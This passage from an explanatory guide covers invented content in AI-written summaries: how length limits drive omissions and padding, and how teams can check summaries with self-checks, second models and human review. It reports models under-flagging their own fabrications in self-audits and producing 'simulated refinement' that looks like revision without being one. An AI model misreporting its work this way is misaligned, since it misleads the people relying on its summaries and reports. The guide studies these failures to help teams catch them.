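The researchers considered two explanations. The first is that the end of any summary might be less reliable because writers usually put the most important facts first. But in a comparison on news articles, summaries written by people became less reliable in the middle and then recovered, while Llama's kept getting worse. The second explanation concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. Llama's attention weights for the last sentence were nearly four times those for the first and middle sentences, which the researchers take to mean that the model was relying more on its own text and less on the article. Mistral, which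 had no such decline in its long summaries, showed similar weights at all three positions.

This is a correlation in two models. Some shift is unavoidable because the first sentence of a summary has no earlier summary text to draw on. Running out of facts could produce the same decline, and the study doesn't separate the two explanations.

Yang and colleagues also tried four remedies on Llama's long summaries of 7,000-token articles:

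| Method | First fifth | Last fifth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Summarise 2,048-token pieces, then merge | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Process the article with sparser attention | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Use a version of Llama trained for long output | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Favour the source over memory when choosing words | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

The researchers prefer the first remedy because it nearly closed the gap between the end of the summary and the rest. The last remedy improved the earlier parts and left the ending unchanged. This widened the gap, which makes the remedy look harmful by that measure, but its average score is as high as that of the merged summaries. The scores cover only faithfulness, so they don't show what the merging left out. In the experiments on clinical notes and phone screens, extra stages lost information.

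### What a tight limit removes

To meet a tight length limit, a model has to leave something out, and it often drops qualifiers first. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini reduce 300 sections of quarterly financial reports to a fixed number of bullet points, about 4% of the original length. Facts that put a headline result in context, such as caveats and comparisons, made up 25% of the facts in the reports but 9% of those in the summaries.

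Two other models then read either the full section or the summary and decided whether the company's outlook was good, bad or neutral. Reading the summary instead of the full section changed the decision in 31.5% of cases, while rereading the full section changed it in 7.0%. When the researchers added the missing context to summaries that had changed a decision, the original decision returned in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% when they added the same number of other facts.

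A summary with no invented claims can still mislead by dropping the limits on a claim. The claim then becomes broader than the source's, as in the science summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee studied.

Lee and colleagues also kept the number of bullet points the same but asked for each important point together with the comparison or caveat needed to interpret it. The share of changed decisions fell from 31.5% to 21.2%. On transcripts of earnings calls, where the ordinary summaries had kept more of the context, the improvement was small enough to be chance. Allowing more bullet points without changing the instruction was less effective. In a smaller test with 5 to 40 bullet points, the share of changed decisions stayed well above the rate for rereading. Models made the decisions, so the effect on human investors is unknown.

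Models also drop hedges when nobody asks them to be brief. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models rewrite single sentences from research papers and X-ray reports. Most were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to make a sentence sound more certain as less certain. One report gave chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding, and the rewrite gave it as the explanation. The researchers note that leaving out a hedge may shorten the text, so a word limit could add to the tendency, but they didn't test one.

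Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five successive paraphrases. When a summary is too long, a team should therefore have the model write a new one from the source each time instead of repeatedly shortening the last draft.

A tight limit also leaves little room for quotation, so a summary might shorten the user's "I moved last month" to "relocation" and list it as though it were a reason for cancelling. None of these studies measured how often that happens, but Google's researchers found that their small model left out crucial details when they asked it to be concise.

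The omissions matter most when readers' needs are hard to predict. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, had the model qwen3.8-flash shorten 300 passages to at most a quarter of their tokens. Some summaries were for a reader with unknown questions, and others were written to answer one particular question. Another model then used the summaries to judge possible answers:

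| Text the model read | Accuracy on the known question | Accuracy on later questions |
|---|---|---|
| General summary | 75.4% | 76.1% |
| Summary written for the known question | 88.5% | 65.4% |
| Randomly chosen sentences | 67.3% | 68.3% |

The focused summary did no better on later questions than sentences picked at random. A support team can accept that if its agents can open the full conversation. If the summary replaces the conversation, the prompt should allow a longer summary with a broader focus.

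### The gym conversation in 20 words and in 150

A faithful summary of the gym conversation can state all four of its facts in 38 words:

> The user asked how to cancel a gym membership by email and said they had moved last month. The assistant told them to email their name and membership number, and added that many gyms require 30 days' notice.

With a limit of 20 words, a model could leave out the move and the notice period. Or it could squeeze everything in:

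> User is cancelling gym membership by email after moving. Assistant: send name and membership number; gyms require 30 days' notice.

This version mentions all four facts but distorts three of them. It turns a question about cancelling into a decision to cancel, suggests with "after moving" that the move was the reason, and changes "many gyms" to "gyms".

If the prompt asks for 150 words instead, the model has 112 words to fill after it has stated everything in the conversation. It might write:

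> The user contacted the assistant for help with cancelling a gym membership. They explained that they had moved last month and could no longer use the gym, so they wanted to end the membership by email instead of visiting in person. The assistant responded helpfully, explaining that the user should email the gym with their full name and membership number so that staff could locate the account. It also pointed out that many gyms require 30 days' notice and advised the user to check their contract to avoid further charges. The user was concerned about being billed for a gym they no longer attended, and the assistant reassured them that the process was simple. Overall, the conversation gave the user clear next steps for cancelling the membership. The user left with a better understanding of the process and is expected to contact the gym shortly. No further questions were raised.

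About ten claims in this summary have no support in the conversation, including the user's plans, the worry about bills and the advice to check the contract. Most would be ordinary in a conversation about cancelling, so they make convenient filler.

This example is made up, but Yang and colleagues saw another form of padding. When they asked models for long summaries, the models often repeated sentences or whole paragraphs, and the researchers had to discard those outputs. The remaining summaries of 7,000-token articles averaged between 750 and 925 words, although the prompt had asked for at least 1,400.

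### Instructions, caps and limits on claims

Most limits are instructions in the prompt, such as Clio's "at most two sentences". How well a model follows a limit depends on the unit. *Zero-Shot Strategies for Length-Controllable Summarization* (Retkowski and Waibel, 2025) found that Llama 3 8B wrote exactly one sentence 99% of the time when asked for one. When asked for 50 words, it came close enough about 80% of the time, and it was much worse with limits in tokens or characters. Newer models may be more accurate.

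A limit on the number of sentences is easy to obey partly because it restricts length so little. Llama's one-sentence summaries averaged 50 words, while its eight-sentence summaries averaged 22 words per sentence. The one-sentence summaries therefore had seven eighths fewer sentences but only about 70% fewer words. A 50-word sentence also needs words to join its parts, and the model may join them with a "because" that the source doesn't support.

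A word limit is closer to a limit on content. *Plan-and-Write* (2025) describes a prompt that has the model plan the summary's length before writing. The prompt brought summaries closer to the target length, and a judge model scored their correctness at 0.90, compared with 0.91 for a plain prompt.

A hard token cap is a software setting that stops the text after a fixed number of tokens, even mid-sentence. Yao and colleagues combined a cap with a requested word count. They asked the model gpt-6.1-sol for a number of words that would roughly fill the cap, and the cap cut off 74.3% of its general summaries. They gave qwen3.8-flash a slightly lower word count as a maximum, and the cap cut off 23.7%.

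A length cap cuts off whatever comes last. That may be an unsupported closing remark, but it may also be an exception or a field marked "not stated". A cap therefore works better when it is set well above the expected length and used only to stop endless loops.

The third option is to limit the number of claims, the quantity that matters in the calculation at the start of this section. The prompt could read "Give at most four facts, each with any condition or doubt that the source attaches to it." It should also define what counts as one fact, because models put more into each item when asked for fewer. Llama's bullet points averaged 52 words when Retkowski and Waibel asked for three, and 28 when they asked for eight.

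Software can also choose which claims to keep. *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (2026) describes a system that generates several summaries, splits them into sentences and selects a faithful set that fits the limit. Unlike a length cap, this can drop an unsupported sentence from anywhere in the text. But it depends on how well the software recognises unsupported sentences, and a selected sentence may lose its meaning without the one before it.

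### Choosing a limit from the source

A limit should depend on how much the source contains that the reader needs and a checker could verify. A team can estimate this from a sample:

1. **List the needed facts** in about 30 typical sources, as for measuring recall. Each fact should include its qualifiers.
2. **Write the facts out plainly** for a few of the sources and count the words. The gym conversation has four facts in 38 words, or roughly ten words per fact.
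3. **Set a maximum with some room to spare.** For conversations like this one, 50 words would do.
4. **Set no minimum.** The prompt should tell the model to stop when it has covered the facts, even if that takes only one sentence.
5. **Use different limits for different sources** if the counts vary widely. A limit of 50 words would force omissions in a conversation with twelve needed facts.

The team should then compare the chosen limit with a looser one on the same sources, measuring recall and the rates of invented content per claim and per summary.

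The same calculation can set a maximum length. If 2% of claims are invented independently and a team will accept an invention in at most 10% of summaries, each summary can have no more than five claims. If readers need eight facts, cutting three would prevent some inventions but guarantee that every summary leaves out facts they need. It would be better to keep all eight, expect an invention in about 15% of summaries, and check the summaries before anyone uses them.

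## Checking a summary before it is used

Prompts, temperature settings and length limits reduce invented content but don't eliminate it, so many teams add a check before anyone uses the summary. The main options, roughly in order of cost, are:

| Check | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction in the same prompt | Slips the model recognises when it rereads a draft | Anything, if the model never writes a draft |
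| A second pass that quotes support for each claim | Claims with no passage behind them | Inferences that a real quotation seems to support |
| Several summaries compared | Details the model adds only occasionally | Inventions the model makes every time |
| A different model as judge | Errors peculiar to the first model | Guesses that both models find natural |
| A person with the source | All of these, and omissions | Whatever the person doesn't look up |

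The order isn't fixed. One call to a second model may cost less than five extra summaries.

### Asking the model to check itself

The easiest check is to add a line to the prompt such as "Before you answer, check every statement against the conversation". But a model can only check a draft it has already written, and that draft may already be its answer. A reasoning model can draft and check before it answers, but the instruction doesn't guarantee that it will. The instruction may even make the summary worse, as the request to avoid inaccuracies did with most of the models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested.

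Drafting, criticising and revising a summary seems to work better with three separate prompts than with a single prompt that asks for all three. *Prompt Chaining or Stepwise Prompt?* (2024) compares the two approaches and reports better results from the separate prompts. It suggests that the single prompt may produce a "simulated refinement", in which the model appears to revise the draft without really doing so.

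Lee, Li and Ouyang (2025), in *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries*, had a model score news summaries from 1 to 5 for faithfulness and edit any that scored below 5, for up to five rounds. Far fewer edits succeeded when the model scored and edited in the same session, so they used separate sessions. With Llama 3.3 70B, one automatic faithfulness score rose from 2.43 to 3.64, but two others barely changed (one stayed at 0.80 and the other rose from 0.37 to 0.39). The summaries came from older systems, whose mistakes were often cruder than an invented but plausible motive.

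### Questions and quotations

In Chain-of-Verification, a method from 2023, the model writes a draft, writes questions that would test it, answers them separately, and revises the draft to fit the answers. For the gym summary, a question might be "Did the user say why they were cancelling?" *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that answering the questions separately makes the answers depend less on the wording of the draft. But if the answers come from the model's memory, the method tests whether a claim is true rather than whether it is faithful to the source.

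Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes (2025), in *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries*, compared sources of evidence for checking 819 news summaries. Earlier researchers had altered details in the summaries, for example by changing "astronomers" to "biologists". GPT-4o mini answered verification questions from memory, web searches or the original article. Another model then estimated how likely each corrected summary was to contradict a correct one. The estimate averaged 42% when GPT-4o mini relied on memory and 18% when it had the article.

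Chain-of-Verification also added material to summaries. One summary had wrongly called the media company Ozy "triumphant" and "thriving". The corrected version, based on web searches, described the founder's arrest, then said there was no news of an arrest, and added that the chairman had stepped down. A similar method called RARR, whose prompt includes six examples, kept closer to the draft. When 25 people rated ten summaries corrected by each method, RARR averaged 0.68 and Chain-of-Verification 0.54, on a scale where 1 is best.

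For a summariser, the second pass should therefore include the source and ask for a list of problems instead of a new summary. A prompt could read:

> For each claim in the summary, copy the words in the conversation that support it and say who wrote them. If no words state the claim, write "no support". Words that only suggest the claim do not count.

This check should catch "the user agreed", because the user wrote nothing after the assistant's answer. It may not catch "because they moved", since the model can quote "I moved last month" as support. The last sentence of the prompt is meant to prevent this, but it is untested.

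The wording of a check also determines which inferences pass. *MEMOIR* (2026), which describes a memory system for AI agents, includes two prompts for checking a digest against its sources. The neutral one allows anything "directly inferable" from them, so the gym user's supposed reason might pass. The other begins "Your job is to FIND A FABRICATION", which implies that there is one and could lead the model to flag sound claims.

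### MirageBench

The MirageBench benchmark tests how well models recognise their own inventions. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 fictional users. One user is a software engineer in Seattle who went rock climbing last weekend and whose cat knocked over a coffee. For each user, the models had to write a dating profile and a letter of recommendation, plan a weekend trip, choose a $100 birthday present, describe the user's home and say what stresses the user most.

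Claude Opus 4.7, which was not one of the 12, sorted the resulting 143,616 claims into four classes:

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Restates a fact | The user enjoys rock climbing |
| Reasonable | Goes one common-sense step further | A user who was watching anime at 4 a.m. might be a night owl |
| Stereotype | Relies on what is typical of a group | A software engineer's home has a modern, functional design |
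| Fabricated | Has no basis in the facts | The user wants a partner who shares their passion for adventure |

The researchers count the last two classes as going beyond the evidence. Together, these classes made up 35% of claims for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 49% for the worst, Qwen3-8B. Fabrications were about three times as common as stereotypes. A human annotator labelled 400 of the claims and agreed with the judge 95% of the time on whether a claim went beyond the evidence.

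These rates don't apply to summaries. The tasks invited imagination, and the prompt told the models to be "specific and personalized". Nobody can describe a stranger's home from three facts about their job, hobby and cat without making things up. Across all models, 58% of the claims about homes went beyond the evidence, compared with 27% for presents. A strict checker would also use different classes. "Because they moved" would probably count as reasonable under these classes, so the 35% to 49% leaves out many circumstantial inferences. Only 24% to 31% of the claims restated what the user had said.

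Each model then audited its own responses by listing the claims and sorting them into the same four classes. The audits were moderately useful for comparing responses from the same model. The researchers used the judge's ratings to split each model's responses into a better half and a worse half, then measured how often the audit gave a worse score to a response from the worse half than to one from the better half. Guessing would give a result of 0.5, and the models' results ranged from 0.58 to 0.83. The three lowest results came from small models.

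The paper describes this as ranking a model's claims, but the test ranks whole responses because the auditor and the judge split the text into claims differently. Part of the success may come from telling the tasks apart. For example, a model that always admitted more guesses about homes than about presents would do better than chance without spotting any particular invention.

The audits were misleading for comparing models. Qwen3-8B flagged 13% of its own claims as going too far, while the judge flagged 49%. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 43% of its own claims, while the judge flagged 35%. Across all 12 models, those that flagged the smallest share of their own claims tended to invent the most, with a rank correlation of −0.60. But the 95% interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so there may be no such relationship. Without Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o mini, the two models that flagged the smallest share, the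 published rates give a correlation of only −0.33.

Sun and colleagues suggest that models differ in how strictly they label their own guesses. A low self-reported rate of guessing is no reason to choose a summariser. Once a team has chosen one, it could use the model's self-audits to decide which summaries a person should read first.

A small pilot shows what can happen when software reuses unchecked guesses. Models kept notes on two users over eight rounds of conversation, and GPT-5.5's notes grew to an average of 125 inferred traits per user. GPT-5.5 kept "urban professional lifestyle" for someone who later described visiting a big city for the first time for fun. The prompt encouraged the notes to grow by telling the models to keep old entries unless a new message contradicted them, but it allowed them to remove an entry like this one.

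### Comparing several summaries

SelfCheckGPT (2023) has a model answer the same request several times and treats a claim as suspect if the other answers don't support it. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes it as a test of self-consistency. The method needs no source, so it is useful when a model answers from memory.

Comparing repeated outputs suits summaries less well. Suppose software generates five extra summaries and keeps a claim only if at least three of them contain it. An invented claim that the model writes 10% of the time would survive about 1% of the time, but one that it writes 95% of the time would almost always survive. The check would also remove correct details that the model often leaves out. If the gym's notice period appears in 40% of summaries, the check would delete it about two times in three.

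Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested this weakness on trivia and science questions. They collected wrong answers from four models and sampled 15 more answers to each question. On errors that varied between samples, a detector based on agreement between the answers scored between 0.82 and 0.92, where guessing would score 0.5. On errors that the model repeated every time, the detector scored between 0.36 and 0.54. Larger models made fewer of the varying errors but about as many of the repeated ones.

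*Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) similarly concludes that several other detectors, when they have no outside information, measure how consistent or confident a model is, not whether it is right. An invented motive or family relationship is often the model's most probable continuation, so a check for agreement is likely to miss it.

### Asking a different model

A second model may not repeat the first one's mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) reports that a second model improved detection even when it was weaker than the first.

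To save money, that method uses the second model only if the first model's answers partly agree. This saving would not be worthwhile for summaries, because the second model would never check a claim that appears in every sample.

Both studies used questions with factual answers, and models may share more of their errors when they draw inferences. In the experiment on illusory patterns by Mai and colleagues, eight of the nine models reported a connection between events that may have been unrelated. A judge model from another company could easily accept "their son Johnny" too, and even strong judges reached a balanced accuracy of only about 73% on added explanations. A majority vote among several judges can correct a mistake that only one model makes, but it won't catch a guess that most of them would make.

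### Sound claims that a checker removes

Any automatic checker flags some sound claims. Suppose a set of summaries contains 100 claims, 4 of them invented, and a checker catches 70% of the inventions and wrongly flags 5% of the sound claims. These rates are assumed. If software deletes every flagged claim, the result is:

| | Before | Deleted | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented claims | 4 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
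| Sound claims | 96 | 4.8 | 91.2 |
| Share invented | 4% | | about 1.3% |

The checker cuts the invention rate by two thirds but deletes more sound claims than invented ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on which claims are lost. Losing a greeting does no harm, but losing "the patient is allergic to penicillin" could be worse than keeping several inventions. If only 1 claim in 100 were invented, the same checker would delete about seven sound claims for every invented one.

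Real checkers can do worse. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) used a language model to check claims in texts whose errors people had already marked. It caught 86% of the unsupported claims but also flagged 27% of the sound ones. At those rates, the checker would remove 3.4 inventions and 26 sound claims from the example. At a more lenient cut-off, it caught 79% of the unsupported claims and flagged 19% of the sound ones.

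When the whole system selected a text for repair in which the annotators had found no fault, it altered the text 83.5% of the time. Most of the texts weren't summaries, and the annotators may have missed some errors. Still, a team should measure a checker's false alarms on the team's own summaries before letting software act on the checker's results.

### Deleting a claim or rewriting it

Mulakkayala and colleagues also compared ways of repairing a flagged claim. One summary said, "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source supported the prison term but not the date. Deleting the claim removed both details, while rewriting it gave "She could face 15 years in prison."

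In one study, the main judge model flagged invented content in 88.7% of 204 summaries before repair, 40.7% after deletion and 47.5% after rewriting. Across all the texts in the study, deletion kept 64% of the wording and rewriting kept 80%. The percentages of flagged texts are unreliable, because the same judge flagged about three quarters of the texts that people had marked as clean. But deletion left the least invented content according to all three judge models in the study.

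A model can invent something new when it rewrites a summary. To limit this, the researchers' software rejected rewrites containing numbers, dates or names that weren't in the source, and then checked the new text again. Of 1,686 proposed rewrites, 913 passed. A rewrite could still invent a motive without adding any names or numbers, and the test for those wouldn't catch it.

Correcting only for faithfulness can also make a summary less complete. In *ReFeed*, Yun, Oh and colleagues (2025) tested two earlier correction methods with Llama 3.1 8B. Faithfulness rose from 78% to about 81%, but completeness fell from 46% to about 43%. Their own method, which also told the model which key facts were missing and trained it to check feedback before applying it, raised faithfulness to 83% and completeness to 60%. A correction prompt can likewise list the needed facts and allow the model to reject a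 mistaken flag.

When part of a summary is unsupported, it helps to change or remove as little text as possible. *Beyond Static Summarization* (2026) describes a memory system that splits a suspect entry into separate facts, because discarding the whole entry could lose valid information. The system keeps the facts that the conversation supports and revises or discards the rest. Suppose an entry says "The user wants to cancel their gym membership because they moved last month", and the conversation supports the request and the move but not the causal link between them. The entry can be corrected to "The user asked how to cancel their gym membership and said they had moved last month."

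Deleting an unsupported addition is safer when nobody needs it, as with a closing remark. Rewriting is better when a sentence mixes supported and unsupported claims, or when deletion would remove a condition and leave a broader claim. Some systems then check the new text and revise it again. The clinical method in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) repeats this until the detector finds nothing or a fixed limit is reached. The final summary can still contain inventions that the detector missed.

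### What a person adds

A person can notice omissions, consult other records and judge how much an error matters. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes an AI summary that said doctors had increased a patient's diabetes medication because of "worsening control". A clinician who read the full record found that the doctors had increased it because the patient tolerated the starting dose, and that the repeat blood test hadn't happened yet. The invented reason was medically plausible, so someone who read only the summary would have had little cause to doubt it.

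People miss errors too. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test on 200 radiology reports with planted errors, such as omissions and left-right confusions. Senior radiologists caught 89% of the errors, GPT-4 caught 83%, and less senior doctors caught 80%. GPT-4 took 3.5 seconds and cost $0.03 per report, compared with 25 seconds and $0.42 for the fastest person. Planted errors may be easier to find than a plausible but unsupported inference.

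People may not check everything in everyday work. Clinicians in the survey *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* reported checking an average of 70% of AI-drafted content, and those who trusted the tools more tended to check less. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors left 143 of 960 AI-drafted notes unchanged. Some of those notes may have needed no changes, so the figure doesn't show that the doctors failed to read them.

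A reviewer needs enough time, the source and a list of what to look up in it. Causes, motives, diagnoses, family relationships and closing remarks are the first things to check. Changes of degree are also important. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* reports a summary that described a patient's moderate heart-valve disease as "severe". To find omissions, the reviewer can check the summary against a list of needed facts, as is done when measuring recall.

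### Which summaries need a human check

The decision depends on what a wrong claim could do and whether anyone would notice it in time. A person should check every summary against its source if:

- **it enters a lasting record about someone,** such as a medical, legal, school or personnel file;
- **someone will use it to decide about a person,** for example on treatment, custody, a job, a benefit or an accusation of misconduct;
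- **it replaces the source,** because readers can't open the original or the organisation will delete it;
- **it gives a named person's motive or state of mind** and someone will act on that.

A summary needs checking even when the average error rate is low, because a single error can cause serious harm. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* describes a pilot in which reviewers found invented content in 11.5% of 356 AI-drafted medical notes. In 5.3% of the notes, they found an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected.

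If a support agent can open the gym conversation with one click, an automatic check and a regular hand-checked sample should be enough, without someone else approving the summary first. But if the gym wants to refuse a refund because the summary says the user agreed to 30 days' notice, someone should read the conversation first.
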